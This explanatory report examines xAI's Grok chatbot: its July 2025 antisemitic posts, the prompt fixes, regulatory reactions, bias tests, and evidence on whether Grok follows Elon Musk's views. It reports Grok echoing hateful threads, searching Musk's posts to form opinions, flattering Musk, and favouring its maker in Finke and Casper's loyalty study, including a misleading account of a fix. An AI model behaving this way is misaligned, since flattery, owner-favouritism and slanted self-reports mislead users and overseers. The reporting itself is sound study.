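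Yet even Fun Mode did not give a two-sided answer to the false claim that Israel was involved in the 9/11 attacks. Across the chatbots, disapproval was especially strong for a question suggesting that Jewish elites want white people to die out. This gives Bicking some support, because it suggests that an irreverent style could loosen Grok-2 mini's answers but was not enough on its own to make it accept these antisemitic claims. But the researchers asked single questions, so Grok had no hostile thread to imitate, whereas the July prompt told it to imitate the thread it was answering.

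### The repairs, and Grok 4's surname

xAI deleted the restored instructions, rebuilt the system that had added them and replayed the threads that had gone wrong. It also promised better monitoring and checks before release, and it said it would publish the new @grok prompt.

That prompt again told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, but now only if "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" supported them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also quotes instructions to treat X users' views as biased, as Grok already treated the media's, and permission to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer. Both changes address the weakness xAI had described. The Decoder remained skeptical, noting that xAI still disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it controls the model.

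Reports differ on whether the line remained after another round of edits on 15 July. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reported that xAI had removed it, while MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reported that it was in the files on GitHub. xAI keeps several prompt files, so the two articles may describe different ones.

The 15 July edits partly addressed a problem left over from the week before. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web. It found a viral meme about its having called itself "MechaHitler" and answered that its surname was "Hitler". Grok could give this answer without a hateful thread or the old instructions, because its searches now turned up the publicity about the earlier episode. Willison (2025) recorded the fix, a new instruction not to trust outside sources about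 Grok's own identity, behavior or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked" to this instruction. The 15 July edits also included a fix for Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.

### What governments did

A Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's content, and Poland announced that it would report xAI to the European Commission, according to Malay Mail (2025). Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, then asked the Commission to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how large online platforms handle illegal content and wider risks to the public. Tar (2025) reports in *X's Grok chatbot faces call from Poland for EU probe* that his letter cited the offensive posts and risks to fundamental rights. The German lawmaker Ralf Stegner called for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Europe's Clash With Musk's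 xAI Escalates on Grok's Rants* (2025).

Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told the Washington Post that broad limits on hateful but legal speech by AI tools would conflict with the US Constitution. Someone defamed by a chatbot might have a better legal case against its developer. According to a summary of the Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025), Persily also distinguishes between a chatbot that users have tricked into saying terrible things and one whose instructions were flawed from the start. xAI largely conceded that user manipulation was not the whole explanation when it blamed its own prompt.

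xAI lost a planned partnership with the US government after the "MechaHitler" posts, according to 404 Media. But that same month it announced a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, which also gave contracts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A later agreement lets federal agencies use Grok for unclassified work until March 2027 for 42 cents.

### Later tests on antisemitism

The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published a comparison of six companies' models on 28 January 2026. ADL (2026) used more than 25,000 chats to test how well the models recognized and countered antisemitic and extremist material. Tom's Guide reported that Grok came last with 21 points out of 100 and Anthropic's Claude came first with 80.

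Grok's scores varied widely by type of task. The ADL tested each model in 4,181 chats, which included survey questions, longer conversations, and summaries of documents and images. Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism* reports that Grok often detected bias in survey questions but scored zero on some other measures. A model that can label a statement as antisemitic may still help a user who presents the same idea in a document.

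ADL measured whether Grok would challenge hateful material, not whether it would start praising Hitler on its own. Its index also covers anti-Zionist claims, and people disagree about when those are antisemitic. JNS reported that the chats took place between August and October 2025. That was after xAI's July repairs, but before the Auschwitz reply in November and xAI's 2026 models.

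## Does Grok follow Elon Musk's views?

Within two days of Grok 4's launch on 9 July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a political question. Many took this as proof that Grok follows Musk's views. That accusation combines three claims: that Grok looks up his views, that its answers match them, and that xAI designed it to work this way. A reasoning trace can show the searches. Showing a match requires asking many questions and comparing the answers across versions of Grok and with other chatbots. Evidence of design would have to come from xAI's instructions, training methods or staff.

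### The searches for Musk's posts

In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports that on 11 July he asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and demanded a one-word answer. The question didn't mention Musk. In its reasoning trace, Grok wrote that it had no personal opinions but that a search might help with a controversial topic. It searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched X for posts from his account containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". Its stated reason was that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then answered "Israel".

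Jeremy Howard, the AI researcher whose post had alerted Willison, saw the same behavior. By his count, 54 of the 64 citations in his run were about Musk. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), users found similar searches when they asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when they asked about the best type of mango.

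Grok didn't always do this, even with the same question. For one user, it searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and, despite the one-word limit, wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side.

A handful of runs can show that a behavior exists but not how common it is, especially since people tend to post the striking ones. But Willison saw the search on his first attempt. If only one run in twenty included it, the chance of that would have been 5%, so the search probably wasn't rare for this question. We also can't tell from these runs whether Musk's posts decided the answer, because Grok might have answered "Israel" without them. To test that, someone would have to ask the question many times, with and without his posts in the search results.

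### Why Grok searched for them

The system prompt was the obvious place to look for an explanation. Willison asked Grok for its prompt and found no mention of Musk's opinions, and the instructions for its search tool didn't mention him either. For controversial questions, the prompt included an instruction to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders", which is nearly the opposite of looking up one person's views. However, the prompt Grok printed might have been incomplete, as the public one was in the case of the Hitler posts.

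Willison's best guess was that Grok could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own. This would explain why "who should one support" gave such a different result, because that question isn't about Grok's own view. He thought there was "a good chance this behavior is unintended".

xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. When asked "What do you think?", it said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". Willison had already published his guess, so xAI's statement isn't fully independent support for it, but the company could examine the system from the inside.

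Research on other models makes the explanation more plausible. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models that they were a particular company's chatbot, then measured their associations with different companies and chief executives. The models favored whichever company they had been told was theirs. The same pattern appeared for the heads of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although their fame also affected the results. A model may therefore favor its owner simply because it can identify the owner.

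xAI's fix was another instruction. Grok's responses now had to come from "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". A note added to the prompt two days earlier had promised more, saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The note was still in the public prompt in November. The prompt archive elifuzz has a Grok 4.20 prompt from February 2026 that again forbids Grok to search for or rely on Musk's beliefs when someone asks its opinion on a contentious topic. Either the model still had the habit seven months later, or xAI kept the instruction as a precaution. Systematic retests on later models would help to settle this, but none seem to be public.

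### How Grok's politics changed

Musk first promised to change Grok's politics in December 2023. David Rozado, a research scientist, had given it the Political Compass, a quiz of more than 60 questions that places people on an economic and a social axis. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) reported that Grok came out left-leaning and libertarian, and further left than ChatGPT. Musk thought the chart exaggerated the problem, but said xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". Then, according to News Sniffer, Igor Babuschkin of xAI suggested repeating the quiz and asking Grok to explain its answers. This moved Grok's result toward the center without any change to the model.

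Musk complained again in June 2025, after Grok said that violence from right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that statement, but he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In July a user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and said he would fix it in the morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. This is some of the best evidence that Grok's answers match Musk's views in particular, because falling birth rates are one of his main concerns. Brookings attributes the change to fine-tuning, though an overnight fix sounds more like a prompt edit.

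The New York Times tested such changes more systematically in an analysis published that September. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research center at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through the developer interface. They placed xAI's system prompts from different dates in front of the questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* gives several results:

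- With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 6 July, which encouraged "politically incorrect" claims, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents.
- On 8 July it said that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". By 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.
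- A version for businesses that ran without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini.

If the reporters used the same underlying model throughout, these differences must come from the prompts or from random variation. That makes the analysis good evidence that xAI's instructions moved Grok to the right. It is weaker evidence about retraining, and the published prompts it relied on were not always the ones in use.

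The shift to the right was also uneven. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes a Times passage reporting that it was most common on questions about government and the economy, while about a third of the answers, most of them on social issues, had moved left by 11 July. A prompt that simply copied Musk's views into Grok should have shifted its answers more consistently.

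### Was xAI correcting a bias?

xAI's defense is that other chatbots lean left because their sources do, which fits its July 2025 instruction to distrust media viewpoints. The premise has some support. Brookings points to the amount of training data that comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and several studies have found that most language models come out left of center.

A correction should leave Grok close to neutral, but in early 2026 Musk praised Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok had answered "No", while ChatGPT and Claude had said yes and Gemini had called the question complex. An xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok was "the only non-woke AI in existence" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Yet xAI's archived prompt for Grok 4.20 included an instruction to present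 the relevant perspectives on questions of values "without expressing partiality", which seems to discourage the answer Musk praised.

Most outside tests place Grok to the right of its competitors, but they differ on whether it is right of center. Rozado's *New results of state of the art LLMs* found Grok 3 closer to the center than other leading models. Promptfoo, which sells tools for checking AI models, placed Grok 4 to the right of most models but still left of center in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play over several turns, found that Grok leaned right and the other seven models leaned left. Forum AI tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 news questions, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Grok's biased answers mostly favored the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude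 and Gemini favored the left. Grok also had the worst record on elections, with at least one factual error in nearly 52% of its answers.

The Washington Post got a different result in June 2026. It asked six models more than two dozen political questions, limited each answer to 30 words, and had a reporter mark which side's arguments appeared. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 40% of Grok 4.3's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. On trans rights, Grok took only the right-leaning position, which is also Musk's. The Decoder saw this as a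 sign of deliberate intervention, but a single topic is weak evidence, and many conservatives hold the same position.

Part of the disagreement may come from the system prompt. The Post tested Grok through the developer interface with its own short instructions, without the prompt that had moved Grok's answers in the Times analysis. The results also depend on the type of question. Brookings gave Grok two quizzes in 2025 and found that it had moved right on the Political Compass since earlier testing, while a Pew Research quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

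Anthropic gave models pairs of requests, one written from the left and one from the right, and checked whether the two answers were equally good. Grok 4 scored 96%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and GPT-5 89%, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*. A model can do well on this test and still lean one way when asked for its own opinion. xAI's own bias score for Grok 4 uses a different scale, so it can't be compared with these percentages.

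### Praise for Musk

In November 2025, around the release of Grok 4.1, @grok began to praise Musk extravagantly. It said he was fitter than LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and that he would beat Mike Tyson in a fight. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that many of the posts were then deleted. When Engadget asked why, xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

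Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, meaning that users had worded their questions to force absurd answers. Some users plainly had, but The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* notes that many of the questions were open-ended. A reporter's tests are also evidence against Musk's explanation. In AI News' *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, the reporter simply asked Grok whom it would choose for various jobs. It chose Musk over Monet and van Gogh to paint a picture, and over a series of professional baseball players to bat in a deciding inning.

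Grok didn't always favor Musk. It answered that the sprinter Noah Lyles would outrun him and that Beyoncé could out-sing him, and it picked the baseball star Shohei Ohtani over him. When the reporter asked it to choose between the slugger Kyle Schwarber and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, Grok picked Schwarber, although it had picked Musk over Schwarber. This suggests that the favoritism was for Musk and not for technology billionaires in general. The public prompt for Grok 4 didn't mention Musk by name, so the cause remains unknown.

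Grok has also criticized Musk. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok told users Musk was not a good person, citing misinformation and labor practices at his companies. Promptfoo found Grok 4 harsher on Musk's companies than any other model it tested.

The most careful study of favoritism points the other way. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked about the stories in 25 different ways, and other AI models graded how favorable each answer was. A raw average would be misleading, since some models are kinder about everyone and some scandals are worse than others. The researchers therefore fitted this equation:

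score = overall average + model + story + grader + question wording + θ × (½ if the story is about the model's own maker, −½ if not) + error

The first five terms account for those general differences. The remaining term, θ, is the extra favor a company's models show toward their maker. It would be 1 if they were entirely favorable about their own company and entirely unfavorable about the others. xAI's models had the highest value, at 0.148, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.082, Anthropic's at 0.047 and OpenAI's at 0.036. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no clear effect.

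One of the stories was about Grok's searches for Musk's posts. Grok 4.3 advised the user to change nothing, calling the searches a "transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had "detected" and fixed, although users had detected it. This answer isn't typical, because Finke and Casper chose it for being unusually favorable. The newest model from each of the four companies whose models favored their developer was also the least biased. Finke and Casper couldn't tell whether the developers had intended the bias. It might have come from training data or, as in the self-preference experiments, from information the model had about who made it.

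Favor toward xAI doesn't necessarily extend to Musk's political allies. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared politicians' biographies on Wikipedia with those on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, using a classifier to estimate how conservative each sentence's author seemed. Nine in ten Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia, but only about half of the Democratic ones were. The shift depended on the politician's voting record, and the most liberal politicians' biographies moved left. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money. That gap is well within the margin of error, but with only 27 and 31 politicians in the two groups, the study could have missed a modest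 bias.

### Did xAI design Grok to follow him?

The claim about the searches is the best supported of the three, at least for Grok 4 in July 2025, because several people recorded the searches and xAI confirmed them. Grok's answers do match Musk's views on some subjects, but Grok has often contradicted him, and a general move to the right would produce much of the same agreement.

The evidence of intent varies by behavior. xAI deliberately changed Grok's politics. Musk publicly promised particular corrections, the company rewrote the prompts, and Grok's answers changed. Nothing public shows that xAI told Grok to look up Musk's opinions, and the searches look like an accident. The only confirmed instruction that protected Musk by name was the February 2025 line about misinformation, which xAI blamed on an employee. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether anyone intended the flattery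 or the leniency toward xAI.
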